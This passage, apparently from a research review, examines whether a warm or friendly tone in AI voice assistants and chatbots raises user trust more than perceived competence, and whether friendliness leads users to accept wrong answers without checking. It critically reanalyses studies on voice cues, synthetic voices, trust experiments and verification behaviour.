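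**Loudness.** McAleer and colleagues equalised loudness, so it can't explain their results, but they also couldn't measure its effect. The sound-energy figure in the table suggests that fuller-sounding voices do better on both traits. In one Singaporean study in the review, speakers seemed more trustworthy when their loudness varied more.

**Voice quality.** The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular, tonal part of a voice with its breathy and raspy noise. Voices with a higher ratio sound cleaner, and they seemed less warm. This was also true for men and women separately in the "hello" recordings, so it isn't a side effect of pooling them. Maltezou advises speakers to reduce roughness and breathiness. The shimmer result supports that advice, but the larger effect of the harmonics-to-noise ratio contradicts it. A little noise may make a voice seem warmer as long as its loudness stays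 steady.

**Audible smiling.** Smiling spreads the lips and shortens the vocal tract, which raises the voice's resonances. McAleer and colleagues found that voices with more widely spaced resonances, which are typical of a shorter tract, sounded less dominant. An audible smile might soften a voice in the same way, but neither they nor Maltezou measured smiles, so their results give no figure for the effect of smiling on warmth.

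#### Changing the whole tone

Speakers who tried to sound trustworthy changed many cues at once. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.44 points for warmth and 0.23 for competence across the six combinations of age and ethnicity. The change in tone explained about 19% of the variation in warmth ratings, conventionally a large effect, and 6% of the variation in competence ratings, a medium one.

The method did not work for every speaker. White speakers over 60 gained only 0.02 points in warmth and lost 0.20 in competence. A test voice based on a single actor could fail in the same way.

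Recordings that sounded trustworthy also sounded warm and competent. Across 216 recordings, average trustworthiness correlated 0.93 with warmth and 0.94 with competence, and warmth and competence correlated 0.83 with each other. The first two figures are practically equal, though Maltezou describes the link with warmth as stronger. The same listeners gave all three ratings in succession, so a halo effect may have inflated all the correlations. In the "hello" study, which avoided this problem, trustworthiness was closer to warmth (0.85 for men, 0.89 for women) than to competence (0.61 and 0.81), by the calculation used above. That agrees with Fiske and colleagues' decision to count "trustworthy" as a warmth word.

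### Synthetic voices and human ones

All of those speakers were human. *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) compared the voices of six people with six synthetic voices from Narakeet, a text-to-speech service. The people were White, Black and South Asian, and the synthetic voices had British, Nigerian and Indian accents. In the UK, 180 listeners heard short sentences such as "Hi, the shops are still open" and rated how trustworthy each speaker sounded.

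The synthetic voices, on their default settings, scored about 0.9 points higher on a 7-point scale than people speaking naturally. When the people tried to sound trustworthy, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.35). The paper's abstract says these speakers outscored the synthetic voices, but only the White speakers did.

Part of the synthetic voices' lead may come from recording quality and pace. People recorded themselves at home on their own microphones, whereas Narakeet exported clean files. The natural readings were also slower, averaging 1.80 seconds against 1.51 for the synthetic voices. One man took 2.68 seconds over sentences that he finished in 1.46 when trying to sound trustworthy. Even so, a tester who uses a product's default voice as the neutral condition could be starting with a voice that already sounds as trustworthy as a person trying to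 sound that way.

Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, made a closer comparison by cloning their speakers' voices with Huawei's voice assistant. Forty Mandarin speakers heard people and their voice clones make the same factual statements in a confident or a doubtful tone, and rated each recording on 16 qualities. Here the human voices scored higher on most qualities. A confident tone improved the ratings of both, but helped the clones more.

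Human voices that sounded more expressive were also more socially appealing, but the clones showed no such relationship. Chen and colleagues suggest that listeners treat AI as an outsider and discount its expressiveness. The clones may instead have sounded flatter. Their pitch was 0.66 standard deviations lower than the humans' in the confident recordings, though the two matched in the doubtful ones. In either case, a tester has reason to check a friendly tone on the synthetic voice itself and not rely on how it worked for a person.

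### When AI already seems warm

Listeners also bring expectations about AI to a test. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They used a language model to convert each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored it from −1 to 1 according to whether it was closer to a set of warm words or a set of cold ones. They scored competence in the same way.

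Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. One respondent compared it to an uncle who is right half the time, a comparison that the method scored as warm but incompetent.

The 41% rise is large only in relative terms, since the average warmth of the 20 main types of metaphor ranged from about −0.05 to 0.15. The scores also reflect how people described AI in general more than two years ago, not how they heard any particular voice.

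If listeners do now expect AI to be warm, a plain assistant will get a higher warmth score to begin with, and a friendly one will have less room to improve on it. A test could then find little difference in trust, even if warmth affects trust, because the voices barely differed in warmth. Adding a cold voice would widen the contrast, but the test would then measure the harm done by coldness, which may not equal the benefit of friendliness. It therefore helps to report each voice's warmth score as well as the gap between them.

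### Building a fair pair of voices

The simplest way to keep everything but tone constant is to use one speaker and one script. Commercial tools make this possible, though not through a single "warm" setting. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings used in ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service: stability, similarity to the original, exaggeration of style and a "speaker boost". Narakeet has settings for speed and volume. A tester who wants a friendly version can clone someone speaking in a friendly way, as Chen and colleagues did with confident speech, or edit the pitch and timing of a finished recording.

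*The sound of trustworthiness* describes another method, which blends eight trustworthy-sounding recordings of "hello" into one average voice and eight untrustworthy-sounding ones into another, then builds a graded series between the two. The series shows whether ratings rise steadily as the sound changes, which a single pair of voices can't show. So far the method has been shown to work only for that one word.

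Changing a single cue shows which cue matters, but it will usually alter competence as well. Based on the Essex estimates, raising pitch by one standard deviation and slowing speech by 1.4 standard deviations should add about 0.26 points of warmth and leave competence unchanged (0.27 − 1.4 × 0.19 ≈ 0). Competence is harder to raise alone. Speaking one standard deviation faster, with pitch lowered by a third of a standard deviation to cancel the added warmth, should add only 0.10 points of competence. These estimates are correlations across different recordings and have the weakness about sex described above, so they are a starting point for a pilot and don't guarantee the same results.

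#### Gender, age and accent

Listeners work out a speaker's age and gender before they judge trustworthiness, according to *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*. If the friendly voice belongs to a young woman and the plain one to an older man, any difference in trust could come from their perceived age or gender. In Maltezou's natural-tone recordings, speakers under 60 scored 0.35 points higher for warmth than older ones and 0.41 higher for competence. Age affected warmth ratings almost as much as trying to sound trustworthy did, and it affected competence ratings more.

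Ethnicity and accent can matter even more. In the comparison with Narakeet, listeners rated the White speakers' natural voices 0.77 points more trustworthy than the Black speakers' and 0.53 points more than the South Asian speakers'. This pattern did not depend on the listener's ethnicity. Ratings of the synthetic voices showed no such differences.

Using one speaker doesn't remove the problem entirely, because editing a voice can change its apparent age or gender. In the "hello" study, men's voices that sounded more likeable also sounded more feminine. Testers should ask a few listeners to guess the age and gender of each version.

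They also need more than one speaker, each recorded in both tones, or the result may reflect a quirk of one person's voice. Many studies use too few voices. Among the ten studies of artificial voices in the Essex review, the median number of voices was two, and the most common number was one.

#### Sound quality and wording

Both versions should go through the same microphone or speech model, at the same volume and in the same file format, so that listeners don't mistake a cleaner recording for a more capable speaker.

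The words need as much care, because if the friendly version opens with "Great question!" and the plain one starts with the dose, the test compares praise with no praise, and tone may not explain any difference in the scores. Transcribing the finished recordings and comparing them with the script will catch any added compliments. A shared script can also be warm in itself. One of the Essex sentences was "You may bring a friend with you", which is friendly in any tone. Every speaker said it, so it can't favour one voice, but it may raise all the scores and leave less room for tone to make a difference.

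#### Checking what listeners hear

Before the main test, a tester should confirm that the voices differ as intended, which psychologists call a manipulation check. One group of listeners should rate warmth and another should rate competence, and neither group should take part in the main test. The Essex reviewers report that 24 to 36 raters per condition usually agree well with one another, but detecting a small difference between voices may take more. Friendliness and honesty need separate questions, as do ability and confidence, for the reasons given in the previous section.

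The warmth ratings should differ clearly. For competence, a statistically insignificant difference is not enough, since a small sample can easily miss a real one. It is better to set the largest tolerable gap beforehand, say 0.2 points, and require enough data to rule out anything larger. The average change in tone in Maltezou's recordings would fail that standard because it raised competence by 0.23 points.

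An experiment by Hackney and colleagues shows why the check matters. They cloned the voices of the most and least extraverted man and woman among an earlier group of volunteers, and had each clone read the same five-minute passage about job burnout. Among the 77 students who heard a female voice first, the extravert's clone scored higher on likeability than the introvert's (p = 0.008), but not significantly higher on intelligence. A test of warmth needs roughly this contrast, although the two clones came from different women and so differed in more than extraversion. Among the 69 students who heard a male voice first, the two clones did not differ significantly on any measure. If the researchers had then compared trust in the two male voices and found no effect, the result would not have shown whether warmth affects trust.

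## Whether people trust the friendlier voice more

If warmth has primacy over competence, making an assistant friendlier should raise trust more than making it seem more competent by the same amount. Most experiments that tested this on AI separated the two traits fairly well, but used typed chat rather than speech. Experiments with speech are closer to using a real assistant, but few deliberately varied competence. Together, the results mostly contradict the primacy of warmth. People give more weight to whether an AI seems capable, while friendliness has more effect on how human it seems and how much they like it.

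### Chatbots that people read

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Fifty-eight people from a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area typed questions to every version. Each person asked about one of four topics (biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships). After two exchanges with each version, they rated it from 1 to 7 on questions such as "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

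Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased people's trust in it by 2.31 points, while raising its warmth over the same range increased trust by 0.60. The chi-squared statistics, which measure how badly the data fit the assumption that a trait has no effect, were 290 for competence and 20 for warmth. Warmth raised ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness by up to 1.31 points, while competence had no significant effect on them.

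The gap in trust doesn't arise because the instructions changed competence more than warmth. Perceived competence rose by 2.97 points and perceived warmth by 2.83. Each instruction also spilled over onto the other trait, since the warmest version seemed 0.40 points more competent than the coldest, and the most competent version seemed 0.86 points warmer than the least. If trust depends only on these two impressions, with a fixed weight for each, the figures give two equations:

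- raising warmth: 2.83 × (weight of warmth) + 0.40 × (weight of competence) = 0.60
- raising competence: 0.86 × (weight of warmth) + 2.97 × (weight of competence) = 2.31

The estimated weights are about 0.11 for warmth and 0.75 for competence, so one point of perceived competence added about seven times as much trust as one point of perceived warmth. In Fiske and colleagues' review, by contrast, ratings of trait words gave warmth the larger weight, 0.58 against 0.42. The friendly version's gain in trust was small, at 0.60, and half of it (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30) came from that version also seeming more competent. Fixed weights are a simplification, but the error would have to be very large for warmth to matter more than competence.

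This result would refute the primacy of warmth, at least for trust in a text chatbot. It also counts against compensation, because every participant could compare nine versions and the friendlier ones still seemed slightly more able. But participants saw the versions one after another and may have thought of them as one chatbot with changing moods.

Most of the gains in trust came from the step from minimal to medium, which added 1.97 points for competence and 0.54 for warmth. Going from medium to maximal added another 0.34 points for competence and made no detectable difference for warmth. Few companies sell a hostile or useless assistant, so the second step is closer to the choice they face. On this evidence, a company that makes a reasonably pleasant assistant even friendlier should expect little extra trust.

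The instructions on competence also changed the content of the answers, which a tone of voice can't do, so a voice that only sounds capable may gain much less than 2.31 points. Kadambi and colleagues suggest that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but the two traits did not interact significantly on that measure (p = 0.154). They showed no sign of interacting for trust either (p = 0.900), so friendliness seems to have raised trust in an inept chatbot about as much as in an able one.

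Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in large language models*, also found that people put competence first when they evaluated language models in general, with an odds ratio of 2.88 in its favour. But warmth was a better predictor than competence of how much people liked a model (a coefficient of 0.41 against 0.27), while competence better predicted whether they wanted to keep using it. A company that surveys users on how much they like an assistant will therefore find that warmth matters more than it does for continued use.

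#### Why a survey can disagree with an experiment

*Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 2,187 people in China. It covered 19 factors that might affect trust in AI, relating to the person, the AI or the situation. Warmth and competence mattered most. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with an experiment in which warmth had little effect on trust.

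Both can be right, because a survey relates trust to impressions that people already hold, and those impressions may vary much more on one trait than on the other. Suppose each point of competence raises trust by 0.6 points and each point of warmth raises it by 0.3. If nearly everyone agrees that AI is capable, competence ratings might typically differ by only 0.4 points from person to person, which would produce differences in trust of about 0.24 points (0.6 × 0.4). If people disagree widely about whether AI is well-meaning, warmth ratings might differ by 1.2 points, which would produce differences in trust of about 0.36 points (0.3 × 1.2). Warmth would look like the stronger influence, even though a point of warmth raises trust only half as much as a point of competence. Kadambi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving both impressions by nearly three points.

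Survey respondents may also conclude that AI means well because they already trust it, rather than the reverse. And someone asked about AI in general may be thinking of what the companies that build it want, which matters less when a particular chatbot is explaining photosynthesis. The experiment is the better guide for choosing a voice because it shows how trust changes when a designer changes one trait.

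#### Agreeable, conscientious and outgoing chatbots

Other researchers have varied a chatbot's personality, which partly overlaps with warmth and competence. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, had GPT-4 rewrite its answers to three everyday questions: what to see in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti and what happens in the film *Song of the Sea*. Each version showed a high or low level of one personality trait. Then 190 people read screenshots and rated the credibility of the information from 1 to 7.

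Conscientious answers averaged 5.57 and careless ones 3.85. Agreeable answers averaged 4.83 and disagreeable ones 3.81. When the researchers predicted credibility from readers' perceptions of all five personality traits, conscientiousness had a weight of 0.443 and agreeableness 0.120.

The content of the answers explains some of this. The conscientious answers averaged 208 words against 141 for the careless ones, and they were better answers because the extra words included exact timings and alternative ingredients. The disagreeable answers were dismissive as well as plain. The comparison is between high and low levels of each trait, so it doesn't show whether agreeableness raises credibility or rudeness lowers it.

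Extraversion had the opposite effect from the one Byeon and colleagues predicted. The outgoing chatbot scored 4.71 for credibility and the reserved one 5.34 (p = 0.031), although the effect fell just short of significance once the analysis included the other traits. Designers often make a friendly voice lively too, but these results suggest they should separate the two qualities, because sounding considerate may make an assistant a little more credible while sounding lively may make it less so.

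An outgoing manner seems to have made people more willing to use an AI financial adviser in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-one people each played an invented investor, discussed four companies with each of two AI advisers, and ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest. One adviser was extroverted, agreeable and open. The other was low on those three traits, conscientious and neurotic. The correlation between participants' rankings and an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.12 after advice from the extrovert and 0.26 after advice from the conscientious adviser. Yet people were more willing to use the extrovert (5.46 out of 7 against 4.89, p = 0.005).

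This result does not prove that people trust charm over good advice, though the paper's abstract comes close to saying it does. With only four companies to rank, random rankings would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.58. Averaged over 31 people, that gives a standard error of roughly 0.10 for each adviser and 0.15 for the difference between them. The observed difference was 0.14, which could easily be chance.

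The difference in trust is also uncertain. Among all participants, the extrovert and the conscientious adviser scored almost the same on "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions" (5.15 and 5.04, p = 0.60). A gap appeared only among people whose investment preferences both advisers had mostly identified correctly, where the extrovert scored 5.24 and the conscientious adviser 4.71 (p = 0.034). Judging by the decimals in the averages, this group had only 17 people, and the comparison was one of 14 such comparisons. The firmer finding is that people were more willing to use the extrovert, even though they did not rate it as more knowledgeable.

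In a companion experiment in the same paper, Takayanagi and colleagues had 29 people try one adviser that knew the investor's preferences and another that did not. When the first adviser had those preferences mostly right, people's rankings matched the expert's much better (0.48 against 0.11). But across the whole group, people rated both advisers 5.69 for knowledge of the stocks. This is worrying because trust may follow perceived competence, and the ratings here did not reflect how much the advice helped.

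### Voices that people hear

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the speech experiment closest to the question. Its 36 participants, Mandarin speakers with an average age of 22.6, heard synthetic female voices that were neutral, friendly, authoritative, emotional, urgent or uncertain. Some tasks involved shopping, and others involved factual claims the researchers had confirmed were false.

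In one factual task, listeners trusted a false claim less when they heard it in a friendly voice (4.42 out of 7) than in a neutral one (4.91). In the matching shopping task, the friendly voice raised their intention to buy from 2.88 to 3.23. Some listeners treated friendliness as a reason to doubt a factual claim. One found the friendly voice too casual, as though the speaker didn't take the subject seriously, and another thought an overly friendly manner resembled a sales pitch.

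The authoritative voice had a larger effect, on a different measure. Listeners chose among three pieces of information, including a false one that the researchers wanted them to pick. They picked it 22.7% of the time in the neutral condition and 77.3% when the authoritative voice delivered it. The friendly voice also raised the rate, from 34.8% to 55.9%.

The friendly voice reduced people's stated trust in false climate claims but led them to choose false political claims more often. The difference in subject may partly explain the opposite results. A distinctive voice may also have made one of the three options stand out. A tester who had collected only trust ratings would have concluded that the friendly voice protected people from errors.

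A sample of 36 is too small for exact figures. The percentages in the authoritative-voice comparison match 5 of 22 choices for the neutral voice and 17 of 22 for the authoritative one. If those were the counts, the true rates could plausibly lie between 10% and 43% for the neutral voice and between 57% and 90% for the authoritative one. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size is not. The fall in trust for the friendly voice is less certain, because the follow-up tests that Zhang and colleagues list show only that listeners trusted it less than the emotional voice, not less than the neutral one.

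The researchers adjusted some of the wording to suit each voice, so tone alone may not explain the results. The friendly voice was meant to be higher in pitch than usual, but at normal intensity it was lower than the neutral voice (225 hertz against 248). In a pilot, 24 other people identified the intended type of voice 72% of the time. Nobody rated the voices for warmth and competence separately, so the authoritative one may have sounded confident without sounding skilled. All the listeners were Chinese, most were young, and they heard only female voices in a single session.

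#### Cheerful, neutral and gloomy voices

In *Building Trust Through Voice*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. Each person heard one synthetic voice, which read either positive reviews in a cheerful or neutral tone, or negative reviews in a gloomy or neutral tone. Listeners found the cheerful and neutral voices about equally attractive, and both more attractive than the gloomy voice. The more attractive they found a voice, the more they trusted the assistant.

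Listeners did not reliably trust the cheerful voice more than the neutral one, even though the test favoured a friendly voice. Each listener heard only one voice, so a halo effect could easily form without a comparison to weaken it. Some listeners liked the cheerful voice because it sounded authentic, while others took a calm voice as a sign that the assistant was unbiased, and these preferences may have cancelled out. Pias and colleagues measured attractiveness but did not control it separately, so some listeners may have found a voice attractive because they already trusted it.

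This pattern resembles the result of Kadambi and colleagues' text experiment, where trust stopped rising once the chatbot reached medium warmth. People seem to trust an assistant less when it sounds miserable or cold, but going from civil to very friendly adds little trust. Two experiments with such different methods aren't conclusive, but they support the earlier caution about testing a warm voice against a cold one.

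#### Older adults and health advice

Friendliness did better in *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults* (Zhong and Ma, 2022). The study recruited 106 people aged 61 to 84 in a Chinese city, none of whom had used a smart speaker. Participants asked set questions about diet, exercise and colds, and a hidden researcher played recorded answers through a loudspeaker. Half heard a plain assistant, and half heard a sociable one that added small talk, encouragement and questions. Every participant encountered the assistant under two identities, an ordinary one called Xiao Li and a medical one called Doctor Li, each identified by a picture and an introduction card.

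Trust in the assistant's ability averaged 4.20 out of 5 for the sociable version and 3.83 for the plain one. The gap in trust in its integrity was almost the same (4.26 against 3.90). The medical identity made a slightly larger difference to trust in ability, with Doctor Li scoring 4.25 and Xiao Li 3.78, although they gave the same answers. One participant said that Doctor Li had graduated from a medical university.

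The same synthetic voice read both scripts, so this is evidence about friendly wording, not friendly tone. The sociable answers also contained slightly more content. When asked whether tomatoes are good for diabetes, the plain assistant said yes, while the sociable one mentioned their nutritional value and offered to name other suitable foods. Zhong and Ma acknowledge that small talk and feedback may have made the sociable assistant seem more informative. That would make it seem more competent, which might account for some of the extra trust.

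Four of these experiments included a cue for warmth and another that at least suggested competence. The table compares how much each cue added.

| Study | Medium | Warmth cue | Gain | Competence cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Text | Maximal instead of minimal warmth | 0.60 points of trust (out of 7) | Maximal instead of minimal competence | 2.31 points |
| Byeon and colleagues | Text | Agreeable instead of disagreeable answers | 1.02 points of credibility (out of 7) | Conscientious instead of careless answers | 1.72 points |
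| Zhong and Ma | Speech | Sociable instead of plain wording | 0.37 points of trust in ability (out of 5) | Medical instead of ordinary identity | 0.47 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Speech | Friendly instead of neutral voice | False option chosen 21 percentage points more often | Authoritative instead of neutral voice | 55 percentage points more often |

The competence cue produced the larger gain in every row. The gains depend on how strong each cue was, so the small difference in Zhong and Ma's row could disappear with a friendlier script or a less impressive title.

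The table is less reassuring than it looks, because listeners who care more about competence than warmth are still easy to mislead if they judge competence from an introduction card. In the text studies, the competent version gave better answers, so the extra trust in it was partly deserved. In the speech studies, the cue was a title or a tone of voice, and neither made the assistant more accurate.

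### What decides the ordering

#### The task

Sung, Im and Duong (2023), in *Task type's effect on attitudes towards voice assistants*, compared practical tasks with social ones in three studies of 123, 116 and 61 people. In the first, participants used Google Assistant for both. They had a better opinion of the assistant in practical tasks, and its perceived competence explained the difference. Perceived warmth did not explain people's attitudes in social tasks. The studies predate voice assistants that can hold a fluent conversation, so the social tasks may mainly have shown people what the assistant couldn't do.

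Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the topic affected trust (p = 0.39). People who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot as warmer (4.37 against 3.80) and more human (4.09 against 3.32) than people who discussed biology or history. These ratings don't measure whether warmth affects trust more on personal topics, and with only 12 to 16 people per topic, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

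A division between factual and personal tasks may be too crude. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz, 2026), 400 US residents played a trust game with human and AI partners whose warmth and competence the researchers varied. In such a game, a player hands money to a partner, who can return some of it or keep it. People trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when the partners were low in warmth. The task isn't personal, but the partner's intentions determine whether the player gets any money back.

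That suggests a better rule. Warmth should matter more when an adviser's motives could harm people, and competence when its mistakes could. Someone who asks how much melatonin is safe mostly risks getting a wrong answer. If the assistant then recommends a brand and offers to order it, the listener has reason to think about its motives as well. The rule fits the trust game and the factual experiments, but nobody has tested it by varying the two risks with the same assistant. It also doesn't fully explain Zhang and colleagues' shopping result, since a friendly voice that sounded like a salesperson should have made buyers more suspicious.

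#### The stakes

People with more to lose should care more about accuracy, and Linne and colleagues found tentative evidence, in their work on shower foam, that people who care about accuracy tend to prefer competent sources. None of the AI experiments tested whether higher stakes strengthen this preference by raising the stakes while keeping the task the same. Byeon and colleagues asked about recipes and holidays, and the investors in Takayanagi and colleagues' study had no money at risk.

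In the dissertation *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, Goodman (2024) studied a more serious decision. Four assistants, which sounded like a younger man, an older man, a younger woman and an older woman, gave 150 younger and older adults equivalent advice on how urgently to seek treatment for medical symptoms. Listeners trusted the younger man's voice somewhat more than the older man's or the younger woman's, but overall the voice had only a small effect on trust and on whether people intended to follow the advice. Goodman did not vary warmth, and the symptoms were hypothetical, so this is only indirect evidence that manner matters little when health is at stake.

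It is reasonable to expect competence to matter more to trust as the stakes rise, but this is a guess that needs testing. In Zhong and Ma's study, a sociable manner raised participants' trust even in health advice, though they were reading questions from a script and may not have felt that much depended on the answers. Another reason for doubt is that frightened listeners might want comfort more than calm ones do.

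#### Length of acquaintance

First-time listeners have little to judge an assistant by except its manner. Someone who has used it for months has seen it succeed and fail, and should rely less on how it sounds. Zhong and Ma's results seem to fit this. Among people who never used digital devices, the sociable assistant scored 0.75 points higher than the plain one on trust in its ability, compared with 0.14 points higher among daily users. But only 11 people never used such devices, and three of them heard the sociable version. Experience with phones and televisions is also different from experience with a particular assistant.

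The best evidence on longer use comes from a trial by MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, which is about 11% longer than with the neutral one.

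*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes OpenAI's instructions for the two voices. The engaging version was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions, while the neutral version was to be formal and efficient, keep its emotions in check and concentrate on accurate information. The trial thus compared two whole personalities, so tone may explain only part of any difference between them.

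The engaging voice also led people to make more small talk and ask fewer factual questions, while people with the neutral voice more often sought advice and explanations. In a real product, a friendlier voice could therefore lower the count of wrong facts that people hear simply because they ask for fewer facts, even if they trust each answer more.

The engaging voice did not make people more emotionally dependent. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, both voice groups were slightly less dependent and less lonely than the text group. These advantages shrank with heavier use. People who spent longer each day with the neutral voice socialised less, and used the chatbot in more problematic ways, than comparable text users. The amount of use was not randomly assigned, so people who were already struggling may have talked for longer.

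Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the trial were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more problematic use. Trust may have led to dependence, or the reverse. Fang and colleagues measured trust only in the final questionnaire, so the trial can't show whether four weeks of right and wrong answers made people's trust more accurate, or whether the engaging voice slowed that learning.

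## Whether a friendly manner makes people check less

Trust ratings alone can't show whether a friendly voice does harm, because that also depends on what people do after they get a wrong answer. Even a small gain in trust from an assistant's manner could do harm if it stops someone from ringing the pharmacist.

The most direct evidence comes from three 2026 experiments with typed chat, none of which showed that people check a friendly assistant less. The most informative one found no clear difference in how often people looked things up, but when the chatbot was wrong, people sided with it more often if it was warm than if it was neutral.

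### Two routes to an accepted error

A user may accept a wrong answer without checking it, or check it and accept it anyway. The second can happen because the other source repeats the error, or because the sources disagree and the user gives the assistant the benefit of the doubt. Let *c* be the share of users who check, *a* the share of those who still accept the error, and *u* the share of the others who accept it. Then

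accepted errors = (1 − *c*) × *u* + *c* × *a*

Suppose 100 people hear the wrong melatonin dose from a plain voice. Forty of them check, and 12 of those (30%) accept the dose anyway. Of the 60 who don't check, 54 (90%) accept it. In total, 66 people accept the wrong dose.

Giving the assistant a friendlier voice could raise the number of people who accept the dose in two ways. If only 30 people check and nothing else changes, the total rises to 72, made up of 63 who didn't check and 9 who did. If 40 people still check but 45% of them accept the dose, the total is also 72, made up of 54 who didn't check and 18 who did. The harm is the same, but only the first problem would show up in a log of who checked. Reminding people to check would also do less good in the second case, since checking protects them less.

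Friendliness could also raise *u* if a pleasant manner makes people who don't look anything up less likely to reject an answer that sounds odd. An experiment therefore needs to record both what people checked and which answers they finally accepted.

### Who checks, and when

Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the six questions in *The Decision to Verify* themselves, because current chatbots could already answer most of the hard questions in an existing collection. One of the six asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot said Asian elephants. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one. It also opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search.

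Most people checked either everything or nothing. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The other 54 checked only some answers. They were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (a coefficient of 0.02, p = 0.92). They opened more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

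Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People who trusted them more were much less likely to open a website or consult another AI tool, and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Asking the same chatbot is a weak check, because it may well repeat a mistake. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. Some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found an error, which could explain part of the relationship.

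The chatbot's warmth did not detectably change how often people checked its answers. Its coefficient was −0.59 for opening an ordinary website (p = 0.50) and 0.24 for consulting another AI tool (p = 0.75). But the study could have missed a serious drop in checking. The 95% range for the website coefficient runs from about −2.3 to 1.1 in log-odds. These figures describe the effect on one user, and the change across a group is smaller when most people always or never check. On a rough conversion that allows for this, if people open a website for 55% of questions with the neutral chatbot, the share with the warm one could be anywhere between 38% and 63%.

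The setting also encouraged checking. Participants knew that the browser extension they had installed would record the pages they opened. Most people who began the survey dropped out when asked to install it, and those who stayed may be more diligent than the average user.

People checked far less in a smaller experiment. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) had 57 people click through a scripted chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three answers contained a factual error. Each answer linked to two accurate pages, one that looked like a scientific journal and one that looked like popular media. Some participants got a friendly persona that used emojis, jokes and informal phrases, while others got a scientific one that used statistics and technical terms. For example, the friendly persona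 warned that unfiltered coffee can "mess up your cholesterol levels", while the scientific one called filtered coffee "less atherogenic".

Thirty-eight of the 57 opened no links. Some found the links reassuring without opening them. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot "also pasted source links", but admitted not double-checking them. Participants in the medical study by Bickmore and colleagues gave a similar reason for trusting Siri.

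The rate may understate how much people checked, because Degachi and colleagues logged only clicks on links inside the conversation. In Yazan and colleagues' logs, the chatbot's links accounted for 1% of the ordinary websites people visited. Nearly everyone who checked had searched on their own, so counting only clicks on the chatbot's sources would have missed those searches.

#### Did the friendly persona increase checking?

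Degachi and colleagues expected people to check the scientific persona less than the friendly one, because it would sound more certain. As they expected, participants loaded source pages more often with the friendly persona (p = 0.007). This is evidence against the idea that friendliness makes people check less, but there are several reasons to doubt the result.

The count went up every time someone returned to a page, so a person who switched back and forth between the chat and one source could add many loads without consulting anything new. Persona alone did not significantly predict how many different links people opened. The count also depends heavily on four people who had more than 20 loads each. Together they produced at least 84 loads, or 41% of the 203 implied by the average of 3.56 per person. If most of the four happened to get the friendly persona, they could account for the difference.

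The p-value itself is suspect. It comes from a Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts that assumes the variance is about equal to the mean. Here the variance was 58 and the mean 3.6, and unless the other predictors explain the excess, the method will make chance differences look significant. The analysis also estimated 17 effects from 57 people, evidently too few for so complicated a model. Taken literally, its coefficient for persona (−71 on a logarithmic scale) means that in one reference group the friendly persona multiplied page loads by about 10³¹.

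Even if the difference is real, friendliness may not have caused it. The experiment had no neutral persona, so the difference may instead have arisen because the technical language put people off. Participants with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific persona, while those with high literacy opened more with the friendly one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the first group may have struggled with the scientific answers and gone looking for help. This explanation is tentative because each subgroup had around ten people, but it shows why a click isn't always an attempt to catch an error. Several participants said they open links mainly to learn more about a subject.

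### Agreeing with the friendlier assistant

When the chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was wrong, the odds of people choosing its answer were roughly twice as high if it was warm rather than neutral (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). For a participant with average trust, familiarity and other measured traits, the model's estimated chance of choosing the wrong answer is about 35% with the neutral chatbot and 53% with the warm one. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

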